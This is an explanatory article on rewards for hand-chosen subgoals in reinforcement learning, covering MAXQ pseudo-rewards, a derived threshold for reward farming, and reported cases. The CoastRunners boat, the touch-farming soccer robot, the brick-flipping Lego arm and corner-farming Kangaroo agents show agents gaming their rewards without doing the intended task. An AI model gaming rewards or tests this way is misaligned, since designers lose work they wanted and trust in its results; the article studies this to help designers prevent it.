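# Rewards for hand-chosen subgoals: how agents exploit them and how they exclude better strategies

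## What is a subgoal pseudo-reward, and why do designers use one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the designer decides what earns it. Often the outcome the designer cares about, such as a won game, a delivered parcel or a finished proof, comes only after a long chain of actions. An agent that starts out acting at random may never reach that outcome, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, called subgoals, that they expect to lie on the way. These added rewards are called pseudo-rewards and are not part of the task's own reward.

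### A key, a door and an exit

One example is DoorKey, a small task from the MiniGrid collection of test environments. A wall splits a grid of squares into two rooms, and the agent starts in one room while the exit is in the other. The door between them is locked, so the agent has to find the key first.

The state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. Here, that means the agent's position and direction, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. The actions are turning, stepping forward, picking up and opening. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. An episode is one attempt, from the start until the agent reaches the exit or the step limit.

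What the agent tries to maximize is the return. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define the discounted return as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 for reaching the exit counts as 10 if the very next step gets there, and as about 4.8 if the exit is eight steps away. Discounting makes an agent prefer the quicker of two routes to the same reward.

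*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of DoorKey in which the agent gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door. If it reaches the exit after t steps, it gets 1 − 0.9·t/t_max, where t_max is the step limit. An agent that takes half the allowed steps gets 0.55, and one that never reaches the exit gets 0. This reward is called sparse because the agent receives it only on completing the task. Let B be this terminal reward and b the reward for reaching a subgoal.

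### Why learning from one final reward is slow

*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that the pick-up action has an effect only in the very few states where the agent stands correctly in front of the key, and that the open action works in exactly one state, where the agent holds the key and directly faces the door. An agent acting at random has to do both, in that order, and then walk to the exit. Until it does, every episode returns zero, so it has no evidence that any policy is better than another. Sutton and Barto describe agents wandering aimlessly for long periods, and note that Marvin Minsky named this the "plateau problem" in 1961.

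Suppose an untrained agent finds the key in one episode out of ten, opens the door in a tenth of those, and reaches the exit in a tenth of those. Its first terminal reward comes after about a thousand episodes, but a subgoal reward for finding the key comes after about ten. Once the agent fetches the key reliably, it needs only about ten more episodes to open the door for the first time, and once it does that reliably, about ten more to reach the exit.

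Learning stays slow even after the first success. That success teaches the agent only that the last step before the exit was good, and it still has to learn the same about each earlier step in turn, back to the start. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, attributes the slow learning to the length of this path, because information about a future reward has to travel backward along it.

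### What ordered subgoals save

How much a few subgoals shorten that backward journey is something one can calculate. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, did so for value iteration, a procedure that keeps an estimate of the value of every state, meaning the best discounted return obtainable from there. All estimates start at zero. In each sweep the procedure updates every state at once:

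V_new(s) = the largest, over all actions, of r + γ·V_old(s′)

Here r is the reward for the action and s′ is the state it leads to.

Their example is a 4-by-4 grid with walls, in which the start is eight steps from the exit. With only the terminal reward B, the squares next to the exit have value B after one sweep, and all other squares have value zero. After two sweeps, the squares two steps away have value γB. A square d steps from the exit has value zero until the d-th sweep, which raises it to γ^(d−1)·B. The start square therefore stays at zero until the eighth sweep, and until then an agent there has no reason to prefer one direction to another.

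Adding two subgoals, each worth b, divides the route into three legs of at most three steps. Value spreads backward from both subgoals and the exit at the same time, so after three sweeps instead of eight, every square along the route has a positive value that comes from the next subgoal ahead or from the exit. An agent that always moves toward the higher value walks to the first subgoal, then to the second, and then out.

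In general, subgoals reduce the number of sweeps needed from the whole distance to the length of the longest leg, so their placement matters more than their number. Nine evenly spaced subgoals reduce a 100-step task from 100 sweeps to 10, but a single subgoal one step from the start reduces it only to 99.

This gain requires every route from the start to the exit to pass all the subgoals in the same order. Each subgoal must also work as a one-way gate, which the agent can reach at most once in an episode. Without the gate, the nearest reward after collecting a subgoal would often be the same subgoal again. Zhai and colleagues prove that when both requirements hold, the agent still takes the shortest path. Every route collects the same rewards in the same sequence, so the agent can increase its discounted return only by reaching each of them sooner.

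The key and the door meet these requirements if there is only one door and the agent cannot put the key down. Of the seven tasks that Zhai and colleagues discuss, only the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has subgoals that every route must visit in the same order. Pac-Man, Dota 2, StarCraft II and Honor of Kings meet a looser requirement, that every route passes at least some minimum number of subgoals, but this no longer guarantees the shortest path. An open maze and the game of Go meet neither requirement.

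The proof also assumes that moves have deterministic outcomes, that all subgoals give the same reward, and that the procedure knows the map. The figures 8 and 3 therefore measure how fast value spreads through a known grid, not how fast an agent that doesn't know the grid first finds a reward. To test that, Zhai and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a method that estimates the same sort of values from experience alone. In a 7-by-7 maze with one route, which gave a reward of 10 at the exit and 1 at each marked square, all 100 independently trained agents reached the exit after 36 training episodes. With the exit reward alone, 10 of 100 did. They also built a maze with three alternative routes behind locked doors, where each key and each opened door gave a reward of 2. After 40 episodes, 90 of 100 agents got out, compared with 3 of 100 without the subgoal rewards. Without those rewards,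 the number rose to 74 after 160 episodes, so in mazes this small the subgoals made learning faster but weren't necessary for it. In a larger task, learning without them may take too long to be practical.

### Two places to put a pseudo-reward

The simplest method is to add b to the task reward and give the sum to a single learner. Designers tend to arrive at this sum by trial and error. As Sutton and Barto describe the practice, the designer adjusts the reward and tries again when the agent learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) adds 0.2 for picking up the key in DoorKey and 0.4 for unlocking the door. It also adds 0.01 for each square the agent moves closer to the next subgoal and subtracts 0.01 for each square it moves away.

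*InfoFlow* (2025) uses the same arrangement to train agents that search for answers to hard questions. It splits each question into subgoals, such as finding a central entity or verifying a fact, and gives them weights that add up to 1. It adds 0.3 times the agent's subgoal score to an all-or-nothing reward for the final answer. An agent that resolves every subgoal but gives a wrong final answer still receives a reward of 0.3.

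A learner of this sort receives one number per step. A reward of 0.4 for a door and a reward of 0.4 for anything else have the same effect on it, and the policy that does best on the sum need not be the policy that does best on the task. (Potential-based shaping, a special form of added reward, is an exception.)

The other arrangement is to break the task up, train a separate sub-policy for each part, and let the pseudo-reward train that sub-policy and nothing else. Dietterich's method, MAXQ, is the clearest case. The programmer divides the task into subtasks that call one another the way subroutines do in a computer program, and defines each subtask by three things:

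- a termination predicate, which is a test that sorts all states into those where the subtask is still running and those where it has ended;
- a set of allowed actions, which may be elementary moves or other subtasks;
- a pseudo-reward on the end states, which ranks the ways of ending by how desirable they are.

In practice, Dietterich gave a pseudo-reward of 0 for ending at the subtask's goal and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else.

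Suppose the first room of the key-and-door task also has a side corridor. A subtask "fetch the key" could end when the agent holds the key or when it enters the corridor. During the subtask, the agent could turn, step and pick things up, but not open doors. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent enters the corridor after five steps. Ignoring discounting, the subtask's learner records −105, which is −5 for the steps plus a pseudo-reward of −100 for ending in the corridor. It soon learns to stay out. The level above records only the −5.

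MAXQ separates pseudo-rewards from real rewards by using two completion functions. A completion function gives the expected reward for finishing a subtask after one of its actions ends. The first function includes the pseudo-reward, and MAXQ uses it only to choose actions within the subtask. The second counts only real rewards, and MAXQ uses it to calculate the value of calling the subtask from its parent task. Dietterich used two functions because with only one, pseudo-rewards would "contaminate" the values at every level, and the agent would solve a different problem from the original one.

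In his taxi example, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid has to fetch a passenger and take them to a destination, with a reward of −1 for each action and 20 for the delivery. From one starting position, the whole task has a value of 10, which is the sum of −1 for driving to the passenger, −1 for the pick-up, and 12 for everything after that (20 for the delivery less 8 for the remaining actions). Every term is task reward. A pseudo-reward inside a subtask never enters the top-level return, because no level above the subtask counts it, so calling "fetch the key" repeatedly would gain the top level nothing.

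The pseudo-reward can still cause harm, because it determines where each sub-policy ends up, and whatever comes next has to start from there. Dietterich admits that the programmer has to guess how good each ending is for the whole task, and that this can be difficult. The size of the pseudo-reward also matters. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains options, which are sub-policies that run over several steps until their own stopping condition is met. Each option learns from the task reward it collects along the way, plus a bonus for stopping where a chosen feature of the state is high. In a two-room grid, options trained with a very large bonus took nearly the shortest path to the feature, with little regard for task reward along the way.

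### Sutton and Barto's chess program

Sutton and Barto advise against adding subgoal rewards to the task reward. They write that a program learning chess, for example, should earn reward only for winning, not for taking the opponent's pieces or gaining control of the center, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces "even at the cost of losing the game". In their view, designers should use the reward to tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". They later grant that rewarding "important way stations" is tempting when the task reward is sparse, but repeat that the agent may never achieve the overall goal. They suggest putting the designer's knowledge in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates instead.

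The chess program is a thought experiment, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the conditions under which subgoals are known to be safe. Unlike a key that an agent must have to open a door, no particular capture is needed for checkmate. One game is won after three captures and another after twelve, and a strong player will sometimes give up a queen to force the win. A designer who rewards captures is therefore rewarding something that usually goes along with winning but sometimes works against it.

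Rewards for hand-chosen subgoals can fail in three ways. An agent may repeatedly collect the same subgoal reward, known as farming, instead of completing the task. It may satisfy the subgoals exactly as specified and still leave the task unfinished. The designer's division of the task may also exclude a better solution that skips the chosen subgoals or does not fit the subtasks as defined.

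## When does an agent collect a subgoal reward forever instead of finishing?

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door task can put the key down again, and the designer gives it a reward b every time it picks the key up. Dropping the key and picking it up again takes two steps, earns b, and returns the task to the same state, so the agent can repeat the cycle forever. Whether this is the best policy depends on b, the terminal reward B, the discount factor γ, the number of steps in each cycle, and the distance to the exit.

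### The farming condition

Take an agent that stands where a lap begins and ends. The lap takes L steps and pays b on the last of them. An agent that keeps going around receives b after L steps, after 2L steps, after 3L steps and so on, and the discounted sum is

bγ^(L−1) + bγ^(2L−1) + bγ^(3L−1) + … = bγ^(L−1) / (1 − γ^L)

If the exit is d steps away, walking straight there is worth γ^(d−1)B. Looping is better when the first value exceeds the second, which happens when

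b > B · γ^(d−L) · (1 − γ^L)

Under these rewards, collecting the bonus a few times and then finishing is never the best plan. Let F be the value of finishing now. One lap followed by finishing is worth bγ^(L−1) + γ^L·F, which exceeds F under the same condition on b. After that lap, the agent is in the same state with the same choice, so if one lap is worth making, the next is too.

Suppose the exit gives a reward of B = 10 and is ten steps away, and a lap takes four steps. The agent loops if the subgoal reward b is above about 1.83 at γ = 0.9, or above about 0.37 at γ = 0.99. The next table gives the threshold for some other lap lengths and distances, all with B = 10.

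| Lap length L | Distance to exit d | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1.83 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 10 | 4.61 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

Making the agent more far-sighted, by raising the discount factor γ toward 1, makes looping more attractive relative to finishing. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 raises the discounted value of the terminal reward of 10 from 3.87 to 9.14, but it raises the value of looping forever much more, from 2.1 times b to 24.6 times b. As γ approaches 1, the threshold shrinks toward zero, so any repeatable bonus, however small, eventually outweighs any terminal reward.

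The pattern reverses for very short-sighted agents. With a four-step lap and an exit ten steps away, the threshold peaks at about 1.86, when γ is near 0.88. At lower values of γ, the threshold falls because the agent puts almost no value on a reward ten steps away. At γ = 0.5, a bonus of 0.15 is enough to keep it looping.

Most training runs have a step limit, which keeps the agent from looping forever. An agent whose state includes the time remaining can collect the subgoal reward repeatedly until it has just enough steps left to finish, and then earn the reward for finishing too. If the state leaves out the time, the agent can't tell the last loop from the first, so it keeps looping until the limit ends the episode.

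Farming of this kind is optimal under the reward the designer wrote. More training, a larger network or better exploration will not fix it, because these help an agent find the policy with the highest return, and that policy is the loop. A badly trained agent might reach the exit by accident, but more training would teach it to avoid the exit. The designer has to change the reward, for example by giving b only once per episode or by using potential-based shaping.

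### A subgoal the agent never leaves

Zhai and colleagues give a small example outside the one-way setting that their proofs cover. The terminal reward is 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent gets 100 each time it arrives at a certain square next to a wall. An agent that walks into the wall from that square stays where it is, which counts as arriving again, so it can collect 100 at every step. After the first sweep of value iteration and every later one, the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, is to keep walking into the wall.

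Even a careful designer might set a subgoal reward high enough to be farmed, because the farming condition can hold when that reward is much less than ten times the terminal reward. With L = 1, staying put forever is worth b/(1 − γ), or 10b here. If the exit were right next to the subgoal, any b above 1 would keep the agent from leaving, and if the exit were farther away, an even smaller b would be enough.

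Zhai and colleagues advise designers to keep repeatable rewards small relative to the terminal reward. They cite the rewards used to train agents for Dota 2, a team battle game in which each side tries to destroy the other's base. Agents received 5 for winning. They received 0.002 for gaining experience, 0.006 for gaining gold and 0.0006 for spending gold, all of which can happen many times in a match. Rewards for one-time events were much larger. Agents received between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower and 6 for destroying a barracks, more than for winning.

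The advice is sound but incomplete, because "small" has no fixed meaning here. If an agent could earn 0.002 on every step forever and γ were above 0.9996, it would do better to keep earning that reward than to take a win worth 5 on the next step. The Dota agents are protected partly because the other team is trying to end the match, so it does not last forever. To tell whether a repeatable reward is small enough, a designer has to compare it with the threshold, which is roughly B·L·(1 − γ) for a patient agent.

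### Pacman with a reward for staying alive

The wall example is a calculation, but Zhai and colleagues also trained agents by Q-learning on a version of Pacman in which the player has to eat all the food pellets in a maze while a ghost chases it along the shortest path. They used four reward functions, which all gave 10 for winning and −10 for losing but differed in the reward for each pellet and for each action Pacman survived. Each win rate below is an average over 1,000 test games, 100 from each of ten training runs.

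| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Rewarding pellets in Pacman made learning much faster. After 1,000 episodes, agents that earned 1 per pellet won 78.0% of their games, compared with 0.6% for agents with no intermediate reward. By 2,500 episodes the gap had nearly closed. Even a reward of 10 per pellet, equal to the reward for winning the game, did no visible harm. Pacman can eat each pellet only once and has to eat all of them to win, so an agent can't keep collecting the pellet reward instead of finishing.

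Adding a reward of 1 for each step survived lowered the Pacman agent's win rate after 2,500 episodes from 98.4% to 12.9%. Zhai and colleagues report that the agent focused on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, surviving forever at 1 per step would be worth 10, the same as an immediate win, so the agent had little incentive to win quickly.

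Pacman is alive from the start and does not have to reach anything to collect the survival reward, so survival is not strictly a subgoal. The experiment therefore tests a repeatable reward, which is what matters for farming, but not a repeatable subgoal. It also doesn't show an agent farming successfully, since this one kept getting caught. Its win rate was still rising, from 2.2% after 1,500 episodes to 12.9% after 2,500, so some of the damage may come from slower learning rather than a settled preference for staying alive. Running the same four reward functions for several times as many episodes would help distinguish these explanations.

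### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

The best-known cases of farming predate this theory or came from outside it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle while also learning to ride it to a goal. In the usual account, an early version of the reward rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and the agent learned to ride in circles near the start.

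On a circle far from the goal, the bicycle spends about half of each lap getting closer to the goal and the other half getting farther away. If the reward is p for each meter of approach and zero for each meter of retreat, a lap on a circle of diameter D yields a reward of about pD and brings the bicycle back to where it started. A penalty of p for each meter of retreat would cancel this reward, apart from a small effect of discounting. The distance reward in DoorKey includes a matching penalty of this kind.

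The bicycle's reward was a progress reward, given for moving in a direction rather than for reaching a subgoal. The soccer robot, which people often mention together with the bicycle, had something closer to a true subgoal reward. A team has to get the ball before it can score, so the designers rewarded the robot for touching it. The robot reportedly stayed beside the ball and touched it repeatedly in quick succession. Each touch was a lap of a step or two, and the farming condition is easiest to meet when laps are that short.

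Accounts of both stories tend to omit the size of the rewards and the discount factor, so readers can't check them against the threshold. The stories illustrate how a lap arises, but they aren't evidence of how often designers run into the problem. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) treats such cases as a class and shows that some well-known "bugs" in shaping come from added rewards that are not potential-based.

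CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which the player also earns points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track. Even so, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

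DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The targets fit the definition of a subgoal because whoever placed them along the course could expect a boat to pass them on its way to the finish. The agent could keep scoring in the lagoon because the targets there reappeared. If each target had counted only once per race, the agent would have run out of points there after one lap. Unlike the reward in the key-and-door task, the points were part of the game itself, and the researchers who trained the agent used them as a proxy for winning the race.

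### When the loop is not the best policy

An agent can also get stuck in a loop that yields less reward than finishing would. The behavior looks the same from outside, but the cause is different, and better training can help in this case. Recent experiments on Atari games seem to show this second kind of loop.

*Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) studied three games in which agents tend to chase early, easy points. As in CoastRunners, the reward is the game's own score. In Kangaroo, the player should climb ladders to reach a joey at the top of the screen, but trained agents stay in a corner on the ground floor and punch enemies. In Seaquest, agents keep shooting when their submarine should surface for oxygen or pick up divers. In Donkey Kong, the player has to climb past rolling barrels to reach a princess.

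The method, called H²RL, first trains several options, each on one skill. Domain experts chose the skills, changed the game to make each one easier to practice, and wrote a separate reward for each. For example, the climbing option in Kangaroo trained in a version of the game without coconuts and received a reward of 20 for reaching certain positions. The skills in Donkey Kong were climbing, using a hammer and jumping over barrels.

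A set of hand-written rules, called the logic manager, then picks an option to suit the situation. In Donkey Kong, the rules are to climb if nothing is nearby, use the hammer if there is one on the player's level, and jump if a barrel is close. During pretraining, an ordinary neural network learns to play alongside this manager, and a third component sets how much weight each gets in choosing the next action. Finally, Ye and colleagues remove the rules and options and continue to train the network alone on the game's score.

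For comparison, they trained the same kind of network from scratch with PPO, a standard algorithm for deep reinforcement learning. The mean scores were as follows.

| Game | PPO from scratch | Network, rules and options together | Pretrained network alone | Pretrained network after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 3,247 | 2,812 | 1,802 | 4,759 |
| Kangaroo | 14,592 | 5,148 | 2,754 | 131,842 |
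| Donkey Kong | 4,536 | 33,690 | 87,780 | 216,793 |

Kangaroo is the most informative of the three, because Ye and colleagues also recorded how high the agents climbed. Over 30 runs, PPO never reached the second floor, and neither did two other standard algorithms, DQN and C51. The network combined with the rules and options always reached the second floor and reached the fourth in half of the runs. Pretrained versions of DQN and C51 reached the fourth floor every time.

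Anyone who picked PPO or C51 agents by score alone would have kept the ones that were farming. PPO scored 14,592 points without leaving the ground floor, nearly three times as many as the combined agent that climbed. The C51 agent trained from scratch scored 13,854 in its corner, while the pretrained C51 agent, which always reached the fourth floor, scored 8,193. With DQN, however, the pretrained agent that climbed also scored far more, 114,665 points against 14,822.

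Further training then raised the pretrained network's score to 131,842 points, about nine times the score from farming the corner. The reward was the same game score throughout, so farming the corner was not the best strategy under that reward. PPO had settled on it and never found the better one. The comparison is inexact because the scores are undiscounted totals, while the agents trained with γ = 0.99. Still, if farming the corner were optimal, one would expect further training on the game score to push the pretrained agent back down to the corner's score, and it did not.

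The rules of the game help to explain the difference. In the farming condition, finishing ends the episode, so the agent gives up all later reward. In Ye and colleagues' setup, Kangaroo restarts at the first level after the level ends, so the agent can finish repeatedly. Suppose the exit in the worked example returned the agent to its starting point, ten steps from the exit. Finishing would then be worth γ^(d−1)B/(1 − γ^d). The threshold for b would rise to about 2.81 at γ = 0.9 and about 3.88 at γ = 0.99, and it would approach 4, the value at which the loop and the exit give the same reward per step. A higher γ now favors finishing because both rewards repeat.

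When Ye and colleagues replaced the logic manager, which uses hand-written rules, with a neural one, the agent scored 10,601 in Kangaroo and never reached the third floor. An agent that had no manager but received the positions of the objects on the screen as extra input scored 14,247 and didn't reach it either. The rules by themselves scored only about 2,200 points and reached the third floor in 30% of runs. So the rules seem to have helped mainly by getting the network out of the corner early, after which it could learn from rewards that the PPO agent never received.

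The method helped least in Seaquest, where pretraining lowered the scores of PPO, DQN and C51. Ye and colleagues suggest that poorly chosen rules or options may be the cause. Further training brought the PPO network to 4,759, but C51 without pretraining scored 4,381, and both scores varied by 1,000 points or more. In Donkey Kong the gain was large but uneven, with a mean of 216,793 and a standard deviation of 125,655. When Ye and colleagues replaced the buttons with continuous controls, the combined agent scored 84,665 in Kangaroo, against 1,785 for PPO, and 10,818 in Donkey Kong, against 3,836.

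Two things make the headline figures harder to interpret. The options were trained before the main agent started, so the pretrained agents benefited from more training than PPO did. The floor counts are for the agents after pretraining, not for the agent that later scored 131,842. That score is much too high to have come from the old corner, but it doesn't by itself prove that the agent was finishing the level, because it could have collected points in some other way.

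H²RL still uses hand-chosen subgoals. In Kangaroo, domain experts chose certain positions, and the agent gets a pseudo-reward of 20 for reaching them. As in Dietterich's MAXQ, the pseudo-reward trains only the option it belongs to, here climbing. It isn't part of the score that the final agent learns from, so the final agent can't keep collecting it. The game's score still includes repeatable points for punching enemies, and an agent would keep collecting those if that scored more than finishing the level.

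## How can an agent satisfy the subgoals and still not finish the task?

A designer can stop reward farming by giving each subgoal reward at most once per episode, but the agent may still leave the task unfinished. It can run out of time, pass a badly written subgoal test, reach a subgoal in a state from which it can't continue, or go back and forth between two subtasks that both count as complete.

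### Subgoals that use up the time

Suppose an episode is long enough for only one of two routes. On the first, the agent collects four subgoals worth 1 each, and then time runs out. On the second, it collects two subgoals and finishes the task for a terminal reward of 1.5. Without discounting, the agent earns 4 on the first route and 3.5 on the second. The policy that maximizes reward therefore never finishes the task, even though it collects each reward only once.

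Finishing costs the agent two subgoals, so the terminal reward has to be more than 2 to reverse the result. More generally, let n be the largest number of subgoals the agent can collect without finishing, and m the largest number it can collect on a route that finishes. If each subgoal is worth b, finishing is the best policy when

B > (n − m) · b

A subgoal's reward can discourage an agent from finishing only if the agent gives up that reward by finishing. In the key-and-door task it gives up none, because every route to the exit earns the rewards for both the key and the door. For the same reason, rewarding Dota 2 agents more for destroying a barracks than for winning isn't necessarily a mistake. If a team would destroy the barracks on its way to winning, that reward doesn't affect whether it chooses to finish the game.

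The conflict also depends on the time limit. If the episode were long enough to collect all four subgoals and then finish the task, the agent would earn 5.5 and the conflict would disappear. A designer who later shortened episodes to save computing time could recreate the conflict without changing the reward.

An agent that sometimes fails to finish needs a larger terminal reward, B. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and that by trying it gives up the two extra subgoals whether or not it succeeds. Trying then earns 2 + pB on average, while not trying earns 4, so trying is better only if B is above 2/p. A terminal reward of 5 is enough for an agent that always succeeds, but one that succeeds a quarter of the time needs more than 8. Early in training, an agent can therefore learn to stop trying to finish, and it then misses the practice it needs to improve.

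### The Lego-stacking robot

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Their fullest reward had these parts:

| State of the task | Reward per step |
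|---|---|
| Fingers away from the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as they get closer |
| Fingers inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it nears the stacking position |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

At every step, the arm received only the highest reward that applied. It could therefore earn the same reward repeatedly by keeping the condition true, but not all of the failures below depend on this.

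No agent learned the task with the stacking reward alone. When agents also received a reward of 0.25 for lifting the brick, they slowly learned to grasp it. A further 0.125 for reaching the brick made them learn this faster, but they still did not learn to stack. From ordinary starting positions, agents learned to stack only with the full reward, which included two distance terms. In a final test of 1,000 random starts, a trained policy stacked the bricks 95.5% of the time.

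One of the failures Popov and colleagues saw while designing the reward was that the arm didn't stack the bricks, because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. With the amounts in the table, a skilled arm would still earn more by stacking. Suppose it has 100 steps left, and stacking takes 10 steps during which it earns nothing. Holding the brick at 0.25 per step earns 25, and stacking earns 90. But if a failed attempt earns nothing, stacking earns more on average only if the arm succeeds more than about 28% of the time. If the arm can earn 0.5 per step by holding the brick near the stacking position, it has to succeed more than about 56% of the time. Popov and colleagues don't give the amounts they were using when they saw this failure, so the calculation shows how it can arise but can't establish why it happened in their case.

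In the best-known failure, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The designers meant the 3 cm test to detect a grasp, because they assumed the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But an early version measured the height of the wrong point on the brick, and flipping the brick raised that point enough to earn the grasping reward.

Retellings often get the reward slightly wrong. The arm received a fixed reward once the brick's bottom face was above 3 cm, but DeepMind's post describes a reward for the height of that face, which suggests that higher was better. One of the post's authors corrects this in a comment below *Specification gaming*, a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong. A reader had asked why the arm didn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the bottom face further. That would have been harder and earned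 the same reward. DeepMind also presents the case as an example of a poorly described final outcome, but in the paper the faulty test was for the grasping subgoal, and stacking had a separate test.

A one-time grasping reward would not have fixed this, because the arm could have collected it by flipping the brick, without learning to grasp.

Popov and colleagues don't say exactly how they corrected the test. Their published reward uses the brick's height above the table and measures distances from a point roughly in the center of the brick. Flipping a brick hardly moves its center, so if they also measured height from that point, the arm would have had to lift the brick to earn the reward. DeepMind suggests a stricter description of a stacked brick, in which the top face must be above the bottom face and the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. Conditions like these exclude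 the wrong states a designer has thought of, but an agent may still find others.

### Subgoals reached in a bad state

Popov and colleagues also saw the arm grasp the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. The arm really was holding the brick, so a better test for grasping would not have helped. The reward was the same for every grasp, although some made the next step harder. An arm with a bad grip may have to put the brick down and pick it up again, and it has only 7.5 seconds for the whole task.

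A robot can meet one skill's end condition but leave itself, the objects or the camera view in a state from which the next skill can't run. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) calls this a semantic handoff failure. Much of the recent evidence comes from robots that carry out a chain of separately trained skills. Many of these robots learned by imitating demonstrations, so their failures show that a completed subtask can be a bad starting point for the next one, but not that a subgoal reward caused the problem.

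In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), a humanoid robot had to walk through a door and then go to an object. Its success rates on the separate tasks implied that it would complete both 89% of the time, but it did so only 71% of the time. When it got through the door, it reached the object 83% of the time. The robot left the doorway in different directions depending on the door's position, and sometimes the object was completely out of view. In another sequence, the robot had to crouch and then sit on a chair, but in two trials its position after the crouch led it to try to sit on a sofa instead.

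The hand-over doesn't explain the whole gap. Two success rates that multiply to 89% must each be at least 89%, but the robot got through the door only 85% of the time in the combined task. The door came first, so a bad ending to an earlier subtask can't have caused that part of the loss.

*Long-VLA* (2025) tested this more directly on CALVIN, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It compared success rates on the same subtasks when the robot ran each one separately, from a starting state like those in the training data, and when it ran them in sequence. Success rates were lower in sequence, even after the researchers removed interference from earlier tasks.

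Small losses of this kind add up over a long chain. If a robot completes each of five skills 95% of the time, it should complete all five 77% of the time. If bad starting states lower its success rate on each of the last four skills to 85%, it completes the chain about half the time.

Training the next skill from the states that the previous one leaves behind can repair a bad hand-over. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) runs each trained skill many times, saves the simulator's state whenever the skill succeeds, and starts the next skill's training from randomly chosen saved states. Training therefore covers awkward starting states as well as convenient ones. This is easy in a simulator, which can return to any saved state, but much harder with a real robot.

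Popov and colleagues also changed the starting states, though mainly to make learning easier. They began some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, and some agents then learned to stack it without the reaching or distance rewards. When they started episodes at random points in a trained controller's attempts, every agent learned the task from the stacking reward alone within 1 million steps.

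Another approach is to change how the previous skill ends. Near the end of a subtask, *SkillWeave* (2026) chooses movements that bring the robot's arm and hand closer to positions from which people began the next skill in demonstrations, up to a fixed number of steps. *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) puts the wrist back into a suitable position between subtasks. In its example, a robot opens and closes three drawers and then puts butter in the empty one. It starts each drawer-opening skill only when its wrist camera shows the handle between its fingers. A system that explored the whole task at once never succeeded, but it got stuck trying to grip a drawer handle, so this comparison doesn't show how much the improved hand-overs help.

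These repairs assume that the robot can get from where it is to a state where the next skill works. *BOSS* (2025), a benchmark for robots that chain skills, points out that earlier methods depend on this assumption and on being able to keep training the skills. If completing a subgoal has made the rest of the task impossible, for example because the robot has broken an object it needs, repositioning the robot will not help. The designer then has to include the object's condition in the subgoal test.

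### How close counts as reaching a subgoal

When a subgoal is a position, the designer usually has to choose how close the agent must get to it. *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa et al., 2024) studies this distance in systems where a higher-level policy chooses the subgoals and a lower-level policy tries to reach them, but people usually still set the distance. If it is too small, an untrained agent never reaches a subgoal and has little to learn from. If it is too large, the agent can earn the reward with imprecise movements and make poor progress on the task.

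Bortkiewicz and colleagues use the agent's last 1,000 attempts to set the distance, rather than fixing it in advance. With their setting of 0.25, for example, the distance on each coordinate is one that a quarter of those attempts would have met, so the test becomes stricter as the agent improves. They tried settings of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 with two algorithms in four environments. In nearly every case, at least one of the three matched or beat a fixed distance, though picking the best of three after the fact favors the method. The best setting varied between environments, so designers still have to tune it.

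Some methods also penalize the higher-level policy for choosing subgoals that the agent can't reach. According to Bortkiewicz and colleagues, a badly chosen penalty leads the policy to pick easy subgoals that don't advance the task. Here too, subgoals compete with finishing the task, because avoiding the penalty earns more than trying for a rare terminal reward.

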